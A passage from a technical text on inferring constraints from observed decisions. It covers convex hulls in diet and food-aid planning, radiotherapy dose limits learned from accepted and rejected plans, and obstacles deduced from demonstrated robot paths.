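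There are reasons to doubt that the best days in the diet study were optimal. A dieter who always maximised protein under fixed limits would have eaten the same amount of it every day, just as the haulier would have carried 7 tonnes every time. The study also uses the same days to support two objectives, maximum protein and minimum sodium. Hardly anyone pursues both, so at least one of the two half-spaces probably has no basis in the dieter's behaviour.

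As with the haulier, the outer estimate is looser if we assume that the best choice was only nearly optimal. As the assumed shortfall grows, S expands towards the set defined by the known constraints alone.

Errors in the record can affect both bounds. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh suggest surrounding each recorded day with a set of its possible true values and requiring the inferred region to contain all of them. If each amount could be wrong by 0.1, the smallest region becomes the square from 0.9 to 2.1, and the limit on the total rises to 4.2. This stops the model from fitting the records too exactly, but the enlarged inner estimate may include infeasible days. Since the true amounts could differ from the recorded ones by up to 0.1 in either direction, only the square from 1.1 to 1.9 is certainly feasible.

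Gross errors, like the clerk's wrong entry for bakery B, can still make both bounds wrong. The method has nothing like the quantile frontier for firms, which leaves the most extreme records outside.

### Computing with a hull

H is simple to define but can be very hard to write as a list of rules. If the record had, for each of the 26 foods, one day with a serving more than usual and another with a serving less, the hull of these 52 days would have 2²⁶ (about 67 million) flat sides, or facets, each a separate inequality. A hull of 100 points in 26 dimensions can have up to about 10¹⁵ facets. Thirty constraints would therefore normally be far too few to describe H exactly in the diet study.

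Checking whether one menu belongs to H is much easier. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, use the definition of the hull directly. A menu x is in H if there are weights λₖ, like those in data envelopment analysis, that satisfy

Σλₖxᵏ = x, Σλₖ = 1 and λₖ ≥ 0

Finding the weights requires solving a linear program with one unknown for each recorded day, one equation for each food, and one equation for the sum of the weights. For the diet study, that means 100 unknowns and 27 equations. A planner can also include these equations in a larger optimisation problem to find the best menu in H without computing any facets.

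Maragno and colleagues used a hull in planning food aid for the World Food Programme, with Syria as the example. A simulator based on experts' advice gave 121,589 baskets of 25 foods a palatability score from 0 to 1. They trained models to predict this score, then looked for the cheapest nutritious basket with a predicted score of at least 0.5. The hull contained all the simulated baskets, palatable or not, to keep the optimiser among baskets similar to those the models had learned from.

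Without the hull, the optimiser tended to choose baskets where the predictions were poor. For a type of model that combines many small decision trees, the average squared error was 0.006 on ordinary test baskets but 0.250 on the baskets the optimiser chose. Restricting the choice to the hull reduced the error to 0.017, but increased the average solving time from half a second to a minute.

Two techniques make such large hulls manageable. With column selection, the solver starts with a few baskets and adds another only if it would improve the solution, so most baskets never enter the calculation. The researcher can also group similar baskets and use a separate hull for each group. With 50 groups solved in parallel, the calculation took 89% less time, and the chosen baskets cost, on average, less than 0.25% more. Grouping also removes the empty space between groups from the region, which in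 the diet data could keep vegetarians' days separate from meat eaters'.

A hull can also capture rules that nobody has stated. Maragno and colleagues planned chemotherapy using 495 treatment groups from past trials, and described each regimen by its doses and a 0 or 1 for whether it includes each drug. A new regimen's entries must also be 0 or 1, and a weighted average of zeros and ones is 0 or 1 only if all the entries with positive weight are the same. A new regimen in the hull must therefore use a combination of drugs that some trial has used, and its doses must be a weighted average of the doses from trials of that combination. For some patients, the hull may contain no regimen that meets the limits on side effects. One of the remedies Maragno and colleagues suggest is to enlarge the hull.

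### Hulls with a tolerance

The enlarged hull contains every point that an adjustment of size ε or less would bring into H. When ε = 0, it equals H. Unlike the loss functions, ε lets the user set the level of conservatism directly.

If ε allows each amount in the two-food example to change by 0.25, the square's side grows from 1 to 1.5 and its area from 1 to 2.25. The limit of 4 on the total cuts off one corner, leaving an area of 2.125. In 26 dimensions, the same change multiplies a cube's volume by about 38,000, so even a small tolerance produces a region that lies almost entirely outside the hull. The effect of the tolerance also depends on the units, since a quarter of a serving of lettuce matters less than a quarter of a serving of chilli.

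Maragno and colleagues varied ε from 0 to 0.8 on a simplified version of the food-basket problem, averaging over 200 random sets of prices. The cost fell as ε rose, and the true palatability stayed around the required 0.5 as long as ε was below 0.25. An average close to the minimum suggests that some baskets were below it. They could find the safe range of ε only because the simulator gave the true score of every basket. With real people, someone would have to try baskets from outside the hull to find out how large ε can safely be.

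Requiring several models to agree is another way to adjust caution. Maragno and colleagues trained 25 decision trees, each on a random half of a sample of 1,000 baskets, and varied the share of trees allowed to reject the chosen basket. Lowering this share from half to zero raised the basket's true palatability by 11.3% and its cost by 2.5%.

### Regions that vary with circumstances

A dieter's limits may change with circumstances such as exercise or illness. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, fit a region that depends on an observed signal s, still with a known linear objective. They write the feasible set as all points A(s)z + b(s), where z ranges over a fixed simple shape and A(s) and b(s) change linearly with s. If the shape is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the region is the convex hull of a few points,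 each of which changes linearly with s. They estimate these points, whereas the corners of H are observed days.

The method treats each decision as a possibly imperfect attempt at the best choice for its signal. Ren and colleagues use two loss functions. The predictability loss is the smallest change to the observed decision that would make it optimal in the fitted model. The suboptimality loss separately penalizes how far the decision lies outside the fitted region and how much worse it is than the best option there. Both losses are zero exactly when the decision is optimal in the fitted model.

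A dieter who wants to eat as much pasta as possible eats 2 servings on a day without exercise and 4 on a day with two hours of it. If the dieter's limit rises steadily with exercise, it should be 3 servings after one hour. On a third day, with one hour of exercise, the dieter eats 3.4 servings. No steady rise fits all three days, and the total misfit is smallest when the limit stays at 3 and the third day's meal is treated as 0.4 servings too much. The fitted region then excludes a meal that the dieter ate.

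Tolerating noise in this way means the region is no longer guaranteed to contain H. The fitted region may leave out observed decisions and include forbidden ones. The method also returns only one region, without inner and outer estimates to show how much is still undetermined.

Maragno and colleagues keep an inner estimate by taking the convex hull of decisions and circumstances together. For the pasta eater, each day becomes a point made up of hours of exercise and servings: (0, 2), (1, 3.4) and (2, 4). If the set of allowed combinations is convex, anything from 3 to 3.4 servings is certainly allowed after one hour of exercise. The hull contains nothing for three hours because no recorded day had that much exercise, while the fitted line would give a limit of 5 servings. The chemotherapy study had this problem because the year of the trial was one of the circumstances, so all later trials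 lay outside the hull of earlier ones. Maragno and colleagues therefore built their hull from the treatments alone.

Ren and colleagues' method also reintroduces products of unknowns, because both A(s) and z are unknown. Their algorithm improves each in turn and guarantees only a local optimum. In a test where a perfect fit existed, the basic version ended with a predictability loss of 1.90, while a version that relaxes some conditions at first and gradually tightens them reached 0.00025.

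Ren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated power system with three plants and five regions, using 100 past decisions to fit the model and 200 to test it. The predictability loss on the test decisions fell from 3.20 with three corners to 1.58 with nine. An alternative that learned a quadratic objective and no constraints scored 2.58. But a model can predict decisions well without finding the feasible set. They also used the true network to score how infeasible and how costly each model's predictions were. On this measure, the nine-corner models scored 0.69 and 0.50, depending on the loss function used in fitting. The simplest kind of region, which has a fixed shape and size and only shifts with the signal, had the best score, 0.34.

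In a second experiment, the capacities of the power lines were known, but not which regions they connected. The method took 23.5 seconds to find a network that explained all 100 decisions with zero loss. Ren and colleagues estimate that an earlier method, which tries all 1,024 possible networks, would have taken about 45 minutes. The recovered network had four lines, arranged differently from the five in the true network. Both networks reproduce the past decisions, but the recovered one would be a poor guide to what happens when a line fails.

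## Clinical limits inferred from accepted and rejected radiotherapy plans

Oncologists accept some radiotherapy plans and reject others, so their decisions provide evidence from both sides of the feasible set's boundary, whereas diet records contain only meals that somebody ate. A radiotherapy plan sets the angles and intensities of the beams. Software then calculates the dose, measured in gray (Gy), that each part of the body will receive, and summarises it in measures such as the mean dose to a salivary gland or the maximum dose to the spinal cord. An oncologist approves the plan or sends it back. Researchers treat each plan as a point whose coordinates are its dose measures, labelled accepted or rejected.

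### Guidelines and approvals that disagree

Written limits exist for most of these measures, but clinicians often use plans that break them. *Assessing the practicality of using a single knowledge‐based planning model* compares 50 clinical plans with the dose criteria of RTOG 1016, a trial in head and neck cancer. All 50 kept the maximum dose to the spinal cord below 45 Gy, but only 29 kept the mean dose to the parotid (a salivary gland) on the tumour's side below 26 Gy. Treating 26 Gy as a hard constraint would make the other 21 plans infeasible.

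Radiotherapy plans rarely meet all their clinical criteria at once. *RadOncGym* (2026), a test environment for software that tunes radiotherapy plans, contains experts' reference plans for 60 patients. Together the plans met 370 of 502 criteria, but only 9 plans (15%) met all of theirs. The best of the nine automated methods compared, which used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, met every criterion in 20.5% of cases, with a confidence interval from 12.3% to 29.5%. Failing to find such a plan doesn't prove that none exists, but for many patients it may be impossible to meet all the written criteria at once.

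When that happens, clinicians accept plans that exceed the limit. Hospitals had to plan a practice case before they could join a trial in oesophageal cancer, and *Quality assurance of the SCOPE 1 trial in oesophageal radiotherapy* describes a plan that gave 41.5 Gy to the spinal cord and its safety margin, against an objective of 40 Gy. The hospital tried an alternative that the reviewers suggested, but it also missed the objective. The reviewers took no further action and admitted the hospital on the understanding that it would keep to 40 Gy where possible.

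Some protocols build in this flexibility by grading their limits. *Daily adaptive radiotherapy in head and neck squamous cell carcinoma* uses mandatory, "should" and recommended limits. *Feasibility of reusing online-generated treatment plans for adaptive radiotherapy in prostate cancer* distinguishes optimal, mandatory, marginal and unacceptable doses, and notes that clinical practice does not always meet even the mandatory criteria. It therefore derives further criteria from the doses achieved in past treatments, comparing the 25th percentile for each tumour target with the written threshold. This amounts to inferring constraints by hand, one measure at a time. A threshold at the 25th percentile excludes a quarter of past treatments, much as a quantile frontier excludes the most extreme firms.

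Oncologists also reject plans that meet every guideline. They may believe that a better plan is achievable, or they may see something that the measures leave out. For example, two plans can have the same maximum dose while one puts its hottest spot in muscle and the other puts it against the bowel wall.

### A model that uses both labels

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh's linear method, which *Multi-point Inverse Optimization of Constraint Parameters* (2020) also sets out, learns only from feasible observations that an expert provides. They later extended it to rejected observations and to constraints that are convex but not linear. The researcher supplies a known objective, a set of accepted plans, a set of rejected plans, and one preferred plan x⁰ from among the accepted ones. The model then looks for constraints that meet three conditions:

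- Every accepted plan satisfies every constraint.
- Every rejected plan breaks at least one constraint.
- No plan that satisfies all the constraints is better than x⁰.

Rejected plans make the search much harder because a rejection does not show which limit the plan broke. With linear constraints, an accepted plan x satisfies aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ for every i, while a rejected plan z satisfies aᵢ·z < bᵢ for at least one i. A solver can represent the possible violations with a yes/no variable for each pair of rejected plan and constraint. With 20 rejected plans and three constraints, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways to assign each rejection to one constraint.

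Because solvers cannot enforce a strict inequality, a rejected plan must also break its constraint by at least a set margin. This margin partly determines how conservative the inferred limits are. A wider margin keeps the boundary further from the rejected plans, but it may leave no solution if accepted and rejected plans lie close together.

Curved constraints need not make the inference much harder. Suppose the hidden limit on two dose measures u and v has the form pu² + qv ≤ 1, with p and q unknown. A recorded plan with u = 3 and v = 2 gives the condition 9p + 2q ≤ 1, which is linear in p and q. The researcher must choose the form of the curve in advance and require p to be non-negative, because otherwise the region might not be convex.

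The third condition, that x⁰ is optimal, brings back the products of unknowns that made the original diet model hard to solve. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh remove them with a variational inequality, a condition that must hold for every point of a set. If f is a smooth convex objective to be minimised, x⁰ is the best point of a convex set X exactly when

∇f(x⁰)·(x − x⁰) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here ∇f(x⁰) is the gradient, the direction in which f rises fastest at x⁰. If the inequality failed for some feasible x, a small step from x⁰ towards x would lower f, and the step would stay feasible because the feasible set is convex. If the inequality holds for every feasible x, no feasible point has a lower f, because a convex function never falls below its tangent at x⁰. The feasible set must therefore lie in the known half-space that the inequality defines. Once the researcher adds this half-space as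 a constraint, x⁰ is optimal over any convex region that contains it. With a linear objective, the half-space is c·x ≥ c·x⁰, as in the diet model.

The reduced model has the same complexity as the forward problem, according to Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh, whereas the full inverse problem is nonlinear and has binary variables. The half-space also excludes some rejected plans, so the solver need not find another constraint that they violate.

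With a curved objective, this half-space can exclude plans that score worse than the preferred plan. Suppose the aim is to minimise u² + v² and the preferred plan is (3, 4), which scores 25. The half-space is 3u + 4v ≥ 25. The plan (5, 2) has a worse score of 29, but it lies outside the half-space because 15 + 8 = 23. If a convex feasible region contains both plans, it also contains (3.2, 3.8), which is a tenth of the way from (3, 4) to (5, 2) and scores 24.68. So if the oncologist has accepted both (3, 4) and (5, 2), no convex region makes (3, 4) optimal, even though it has the best score of all the accepted plans. This can't happen with a linear objective.

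Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh tested the model on breast-cancer treatment. They inferred planning criteria from a subset of past accepted and rejected plans, and report that these criteria can nearly guarantee clinically acceptable plans for future patients. That result covers only one of the two possible errors, including unacceptable plans. A region drawn tightly around a few good plans would also rarely include unacceptable ones, but it would exclude many other good plans and might contain no achievable plan for a patient with awkward anatomy. A fuller test would also count the plans that oncologists accept but the criteria exclude.

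The source of the labels matters as much as the score. If a researcher generates plans and labels them with a formula, a high score shows only that the method can recover a formula of that type. Testing whether oncologists' judgements follow such a formula requires labels from practising oncologists.

Combining patients causes another problem, because x⁰ is the best plan for only one patient. Suppose the aim is to minimise the dose to the lung, and the preferred plan gives it 8 Gy. If the half-space applies to everyone, the model rules out a lung dose of 6 Gy for a patient whose tumour lies further from the lung. To avoid this, the researcher can use the half-space only for the patient it came from, or leave it out and rely on the labels.

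### The plans that one rejection rules out

When the feasible set is convex, a rejected plan can rule out others. Let H again be the convex hull of the accepted plans. If the convex hull of H and a new plan p contains a rejected plan, p cannot be feasible.

Conversely, if the hull of H and p contains no rejected plan, that hull is a convex set that agrees with every label, so p could still be feasible. If we ignore the objective, the outer approximation is therefore the set of all such points p.

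Suppose the two coordinates are the mean doses to a patient's left and right parotid glands, in tens of gray. The accepted plans fill the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, and the oncologist has rejected (3, 0.5). This rejection also rules out (4, 0), because (3, 0.5) lies midway between (4, 0) and the accepted plan (2, 1).

In general, a rejected plan r rules out p if r lies on the line from some point h of the hull to p. Rearranging gives

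p = r + s(r − h), with h in H and s ≥ 0

These points form a cone with its tip at r, opening away from the accepted plans. A point is in the cone if r lies on the line segment between that point and some point of H. In the example, the upper edge of the cone continues the line from the corner (1, 1) through r and falls by 0.25 for each unit to the right. The lower edge continues the line from (2, 2) through r and falls by 1.5 per unit. When the left gland gets 4, the rejection rules out every value from 0 to 0.25 for the right gland, but it does not rule out 0.3.

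The cone narrows as its tip gets further from the hull H. Rejecting a plan just outside H gives a very wide cone, so rejections of plans that nearly passed are the most informative. The researcher would learn almost nothing from the rejection of a plan that gives ten times the usual dose, even though the oncologist would be surest about rejecting it.

Testing a single plan p takes little computation, even with many rejections. For each rejected plan r, a solver runs the same check as for the menus, looking for weights that make r an average of p and the accepted plans. With 100 accepted plans and 20 rejected ones, the test solves 20 small linear programs with 101 unknowns each. If any of them has a solution, p is infeasible. The programs need no yes/no variables because the test doesn't require identifying which constraint a rejected plan broke.

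The cone can look strange in clinical terms. When the right gland gets no dose, the rejection of (3, 0.5) rules out doses to the left gland from about 3.33 to 5 but leaves 6 open, although we would expect an oncologist who refuses 40 Gy to refuse 60 Gy too. Convexity alone doesn't exclude 6 because the hull of the square and (6, 0) passes just above (3, 0.5).

The researcher can add the assumption that lowering the dose to a gland never makes an acceptable plan unacceptable. The inner approximation then grows to all pairs of doses from 0 to 2, just as free disposal enlarged the bakeries' inner bound. The rejection now rules out every plan that gives both glands at least as much as (3, 0.5), including (3, 1), and it also rules out (6, 0). The assumption suits healthy organs, but for the tumour the researcher has to reverse it, because the danger there is too little dose.

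If the researcher also assumes that there are only a few constraints, a rejection can enlarge the inner approximation, which it can't do under convexity alone. Suppose the researcher is sure that a single linear limit separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. Then the rejection of (3, 0.5) proves that (0, 1.5) is acceptable. If both plans broke the limit, every point between them would too, but (1.5, 1) lies between them and is in the accepted square.

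If the oncologist then also rejected (0, 1.5), the researcher would need at least two constraints. If the feasible set is convex and the labels do not conflict, the researcher never needs more constraints than there are rejected plans, because one half-space can separate each rejected plan from the hull.

### Plans that are possible separately but not together

With accepted plans alone, the outer approximation S fitted the data, so S could itself be the feasible set. This is usually no longer true once there are rejected plans. In the example, (3, 1) could be feasible, because the hull of the square and (3, 1) doesn't contain the rejected plan (3, 0.5). For the same reason, (3, 0) could be feasible. But they can't both be feasible, because (3, 0.5) is their midpoint.

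The outer approximation contains (3, 1) and (3, 0) but excludes the point between them, so it isn't convex. Every consistent set here is convex, so the outer approximation isn't consistent either. Each plan in it could be feasible, but they can't all be feasible together. There is no largest consistent set, and a model that returns a single region has to include only one of (3, 1) and (3, 0), or exclude both.

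When a hospital wants to offer a patient several plans, the researcher must test them together, because each plan might pass on its own even though no convex rule allows them all. To do this, the researcher adds all of them to the accepted plans and checks whether the convex hull of the enlarged set contains a rejected plan.

Asking the oncologist about (3, 1) would settle the choice. If they accept it, the inner approximation grows from an area of 1 to 1.5, and (3, 0) becomes infeasible. If they reject it, a new cone of infeasible points extends behind (3, 1). Either answer shrinks the undetermined region. If the assumptions are right, the researcher would learn nothing new by asking about (1.5, 1.5) or (4, 0), but doing so is a good way to check the assumptions.

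If the feasible set is convex, the same reasoning would apply to unlabelled forbidden examples, such as those a researcher deduces from the optimality of a robot's path.

### Rejected plans inside the hull

Sometimes an oncologist rejects a plan that lies inside the convex hull of the accepted ones. No convex set can contain all the accepted plans and exclude the rejected one, so the version space is empty. For example, the record might list the four corners of the square as accepted and (1.5, 1.5) as rejected. Three explanations are likely, and each requires a different repair.

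The oncologist may have used information that the researcher didn't record. For example, the protocol in *Daily adaptive radiotherapy* allows the mean dose to some organs to exceed the originally planned mean by up to 3 Gy. Suppose three patients receive mean doses of 20, 25 and 27 Gy, against planned means of 19, 21 and 25 Gy. The protocol flags only the 25 Gy dose, which is 4 Gy over plan. If the researcher records only the delivered doses, 25 Gy is unacceptable while 20 and 27 Gy are acceptable, which is impossible under any convex rule. Recording the excess over the plan (1, 4 and 2 Gy) removes the conflict. Similarly, the reviewers' leniency toward the hospital's 41.5 Gy dose to the spinal cord makes sense only if you know that the alternative also failed to meet the limit.

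But adding enough measures will remove any conflict, even if they are the wrong ones. With 50 plans and 60 unrelated measures, normally no plan lies in the hull of the others. A new measure deserves more trust if the oncologist named it as the reason, or if it also resolves conflicts in plans that the researcher didn't use to choose it.

A plan's "rejected" label may be wrong, or may mean only that a better plan was achievable. Recording whether a rejected plan was unsafe or could be better would prevent many conflicts between accepted and rejected plans. Oncologists also have different limits. If one accepts up to 26 Gy and another up to 30 Gy, the first may reject a plan at 27 Gy that falls between plans at 25 and 29 Gy that the second approved. *Framework for the quantitative assessment of adaptive radiation therapy protocols* asked oncologists how large a breach of the planning criteria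 they would find unacceptable for each structure, and used the median answer. The median gives one usable limit, but it may be looser than the strictest oncologists' limits. Fitting a separate region for each oncologist avoids this problem but leaves fewer plans for each fit.

If the researcher suspects mistakes, one remedy is to change as few labels as possible. Relabelling the rejected plan at (1.5, 1.5) as accepted takes one change. Keeping the rejection would mean discarding two of the accepted corners, because (1.5, 1.5) lies on an edge of the triangle formed by any three of them. A rejection at (1.9, 1.9) is more ambiguous, because discarding (2, 2) would also resolve the conflict with one change. Discarding that corner halves the area of the inner approximation but is safer if the rejection was genuine.

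A researcher can also give up exact agreement with the labels and train a classifier to predict them from the dose measures. *Optimization with constraint learning* (Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog, 2024) surveys ways of learning constraints from data on feasible states, infeasible states or both. Training can penalise including a rejected plan more heavily than excluding an accepted one, so the user can directly control how conservative the region is. The classifier tolerates conflicting labels, but its boundary separates likely from unlikely approvals, so approval is not certain anywhere in the region.

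The oncologist's rule may not be convex. They might want at least one parotid gland spared, and accept a high dose to one gland but not a moderate dose to both. The plans (1, 4) and (4, 1) would then pass while their average, (2.5, 2.5), fails. Of the 50 head and neck plans, 44 kept the gland farther from the tumour below 26 Gy, and only 29 did so for the nearer one. This fits such a rule, but a simpler explanation is that the nearer gland is harder to spare. Using separate hulls for plans that spare the left gland and plans that spare the right, like the separate hulls for groups of food baskets, would respect an either-or rule.

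Convexity can also fail because of how the researcher describes a plan. One common written limit is that less than 50% of a parotid gland may receive 30 Gy or more. Suppose one plan gives 62 Gy to 40% of the gland, another gives 62 Gy to a different 40%, and each spares the rest. Both meet the limit, but a plan with the average of their beam intensities gives 31 Gy to 80% of the gland and breaks it. The acceptable set is therefore not convex if the coordinates are beam intensities, though it is convex if the single coordinate is the share of the gland receiving at least 30 Gy. However, an average of two such shares does not correspond to an average of two treatments, so a convex hull of dose measures may contain combinations that no beams can deliver.

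## Obstacles inferred from demonstrated robot paths

People who show a robot how to move rarely demonstrate a collision, so the record usually contains only permitted paths. Chou and colleagues deduce examples of forbidden paths from the permitted ones. If the demonstrator chose the best path available, then any path that obeys the known constraints but has a lower objective value must be forbidden.

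Suppose a robot has to go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps while minimising the sum of the squared step lengths. Stopping at (1, 0) would give a total of 2, but the demonstrator stops at (1, 1), which gives 4. A stop at distance d from (1, 0) gives 2 + 2d², so every stop less than 1 unit from (1, 0) would have given a lower total. If the robot can move up to 2 units per step, it could have reached all of these points, so they must all be forbidden, even though the robot never touched an obstacle.

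### Sampling the cheaper paths

A simple formula describes the lower-cost stops in this example. A real path has many states and control inputs, so Chou and colleagues randomly sample the set of lower-cost paths using a technique called hit-and-run. It starts at a point in the set, picks a random direction, moves a random distance that keeps it inside the set, and repeats. From the stop at (1, 0), for instance, it might pick the vertical direction, where the lower-cost stops run from (1, −1) to (1, 1), and move to (1, 0.6). In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set. For longer paths, each point in the set represents a complete path.

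The main work in each round is finding where the chosen line leaves the set. If the robot's dynamics are linear and the objective is quadratic, the set is an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the points where the line leaves it. Other convex objectives need a numerical search. If the set is not convex, the line may cross it in several pieces, so the algorithm tries a random point on the line and narrows the range after each failure. This still covers the set evenly in the end but takes more samples.

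A complete path that scores better than the demonstrated one is weak evidence, because it shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. If three of its cells on a gridded map are of unknown status, it rules out one in eight of the possible maps, compared with half if only one cell is unknown. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and resample short stretches of it. If moving a single waypoint improves the path, the waypoint's new position must be forbidden. Resampling a stretch on its own is valid if improving the stretch always improves the whole path, as it does when the objective is a sum over steps.

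### From forbidden paths to forbidden cells

The algorithm then divides the map into cells and gives each cell a variable, which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. An integer program looks for values that meet two conditions:

- The values along each demonstration add up to 0.
- The values along each cheaper path add up to at least 1.

Every solution to the program is a map consistent with the demonstrated paths. To test a cell, the algorithm sets its value to 0 (safe) and solves the program again. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. This takes at most one run per cell, and the runs can be done in parallel.

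Without any assumption about the obstacle's shape, a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when a lower-cost path crosses it and otherwise stays in cells that demonstrations have crossed. If no such path exists, the map that marks the tested cell safe and every other undemonstrated cell unsafe satisfies both conditions. A cell that no demonstration has crossed can never be guaranteed safe, because the program always allows it to be marked unsafe.

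The five-by-five grid, which starts with 2²⁵ possible maps, shows how much the deduced paths add. The demonstrator took the shortest route around a U-shaped obstacle. The grid was small enough to list every shorter path instead of sampling them.

| Demonstrations | Maps left using safe cells only | Maps left after adding forbidden paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
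| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The 256 maps in the last row are the 2⁸ ways of marking the eight cells that no demonstration crossed as safe or unsafe. The forbidden paths prove that six of these cells are unsafe and that at least one of the other two is unsafe, which leaves three possible maps.

A user who needs a single map can add a preference, for example that neighbouring cells should have the same status. With this preference, the solver recovered a U-shaped obstacle without error in a larger test, after 11.5 minutes of sampling and 3 minutes of solving. Chou and colleagues give no guarantee for the result, because the preference is used to choose among maps that fit the data equally well.

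### Why only the outer shell is learnable

A state can be guaranteed unsafe only if all the other states on some lower-cost path are known to be safe, including the ones just before and after it. If the robot moves at most Δx in one time step, the unsafe state is therefore within Δx of a safe one. This gives Chou and colleagues' shell theorem: without assumptions about an obstacle's shape, no number of demonstrations can reveal more than its outermost layer, of thickness Δx. For a square obstacle 10 metres wide and a robot that moves half a metre per step, this layer is 19% of the obstacle's area. If the path is a continuous curve, the layer shrinks to the obstacle's boundary.

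A complete shell would be enough to keep the same robot out, because it can't jump over a layer as thick as its longest step. In practice the shell has gaps. If the objective is path length, we learn nothing about a wall's middle from a robot that drives straight along it, because no path is shorter than a straight line. The guaranteed unsafe set in Chou and colleagues' U-shaped test left out the parts near long straight edges for this reason. The robot's limits can also leave gaps, because if only one sequence of controls leads from one waypoint to another, there is no alternative to learn from.

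Choosing better coordinates can avoid part of the problem. In one experiment, a robot on hilly ground would slip where the slope reached 0.05. Chou and colleagues divided the range of slopes into intervals instead of dividing the map into cells. They recovered the limit exactly from a single demonstration, because every steep place on the map is evidence about the same limit.

### When a guaranteed cell is really forbidden

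The guaranteed unsafe set can be trusted if the true map satisfies every condition in the program, because any cell that is unsafe in all solutions is then unsafe in the true map. But the program uses only a gridded, sampled version of the world, and the true map might not satisfy its conditions if that version is inaccurate.

For robots that move in discrete steps, Chou and colleagues prove that the estimate stays inside the obstacle if the obstacle is at least one step thick. For continuous paths, they need to assume that no cell contains both safe and unsafe points, and that the recorded times include at least one moment in every cell the path crosses.

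The second assumption is easy to violate. Suppose a path better than the demonstrated one clips the corner of an obstacle between two recorded moments. The program infers that the path is forbidden, but the cell that made it forbidden is missing from the record. If all the recorded cells except one are known to be safe, the program marks that one as unsafe, even though it may be empty floor. Chou and colleagues prove that a cell wrongly marked unsafe can be no further from the obstacle than the robot could travel, at top speed, during the longest resampled stretch. In a test with a simulated car, that stretch could last 14.1 seconds, so the bound was very loose, and a cluster of safe cells ended up in the guaranteed unsafe set.

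Later demonstrations can correct such errors. If the robot in one of them drives through a cell that the program had marked unsafe, the algorithm discards the more efficient path that led to the error. Chou and colleagues report that the wrongly marked cells disappear as demonstrations accumulate, but a planner that uses the map before then will avoid some safe places.

### Demonstrators who miss the best path

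People seldom drive an optimal path. The simple remedy described earlier is to divide the demonstration's value by 1 + δ and treat only paths with values below the result as forbidden. In the two-step example, δ = 0.25 lowers the threshold from 4 to 3.2, and the forbidden disc loses 40% of its area. With δ = 1 the threshold is 2, which is the value of the direct path, so we can no longer infer an obstacle from the detour.

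Chou and colleagues' second remedy keeps the doubtful paths and gives each one a probability of being forbidden. The cell values become probabilities, and the values along a path forbidden with probability p must add up to at least p. They tried this with people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. Paths with less than 0.9 times the demonstration's objective value counted as certainly forbidden. Above that, the probability fell linearly to zero at the demonstration's value, so a path at 0.95 times that value had a probability of 0.5.

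The driving test had the largest error of Chou and colleagues' experiments, which they expected because some paths are mislabeled. The 0.9 is also an assumption about how well people drive. If a driver's route was 15% longer than necessary, the program would treat some safe routes as certainly forbidden. Both remedies still require the demonstration to obey the constraint, because the program marks every cell the demonstration crosses as safe.

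### Obstacles with an assumed shape

A grid becomes unmanageable when the constraint involves many quantities. Limits on the position and orientation of a robot's hand involve six, and dividing each into 20 intervals gives 64 million cells. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a formula for the obstacle that has a few unknown parameters, such as the positions of a box's sides. The program looks for parameters that put every demonstrated state outside the obstacle and at least one state of each path that does better than a demonstration on the task's objective inside it.

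The formula makes it possible to determine from the data whether places that no path has visited are safe. Suppose that the obstacle in the two-step example is a single box with horizontal and vertical sides, and that the robot may touch its edge. The box must contain the forbidden disc, so it also contains the square around the disc, which runs from 0 to 2 horizontally and from −1 to 1 vertically. The safe points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) lie on the left, top and right sides of this square, so the box's left side must be at 0, its top at 1 and its right side at 2. Its bottom is at −1 or lower, but the exact position is unknown.

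The guaranteed unsafe set is then the whole square, including its middle, so the shell theorem no longer limits what can be learned. The guaranteed safe set (the inner approximation) is everything outside the square except the strip directly below it.

A planner can test any point by running the program with the point forced to be safe, as the grid method does for a cell, and again with it forced to be unsafe. If the first run has no solution, the point is guaranteed unsafe. If the second has none, the point is guaranteed safe. If both have solutions, the point is undetermined. Another program finds how large a box around the point has the same status, so the planner need not check points one at a time.

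These guarantees hold if the formula is right, but people often don't know how many boxes an obstacle needs. Chou and colleagues start with one and add another whenever no solution exists. This finds the smallest number of boxes that fits the data, which may be smaller than the true number. Suppose there are two pillars and no demonstration has gone near the second. One box fits the data, so the method wrongly guarantees that the second pillar is safe. Using more boxes than necessary keeps the guarantees valid but makes both sets smaller. The data alone cannot show that the number is large enough, because another obstacle may lie where no demonstration went.

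Both effects appeared in a test on a U-shaped obstacle that takes three boxes to describe. After two demonstrations the program still used only two boxes and marked some safe places as unsafe. The third demonstration required a third box, which removed the error but shrank the guaranteed sets. A diagonal obstacle, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly, needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations.

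Three experiments used more complicated systems:

- A robot arm with seven joints had to keep its hand within a box of positions and angles. Seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations gave guaranteed sets that contained no errors and almost filled the true ones. With five demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality, the program at first forbade too wide a range of one angle, and the fifth demonstration corrected most of this.
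- For a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) with limits on three rotation speeds, two demonstrations recovered the limits exactly.
- For an arm pushing a block, where only a simulator could predict the block's motion, two demonstrations gave sets without any misclassified points.

Chou and colleagues obtained these results with demonstrations they had picked to be informative. In a version of the U-shaped test with random demonstrations, they still recovered the obstacle but needed more demonstrations.

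### Local optimality and uncertain objectives

Comparing a demonstration with every path that scores better on the objective assumes that the demonstration was the best allowed path. But a person may find a good route on one side of a building and never consider the other. If the route on the other side is shorter, the method would mark that side as forbidden. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, assume only that no small change would have improved the path. They also allow for some uncertainty about the objective.

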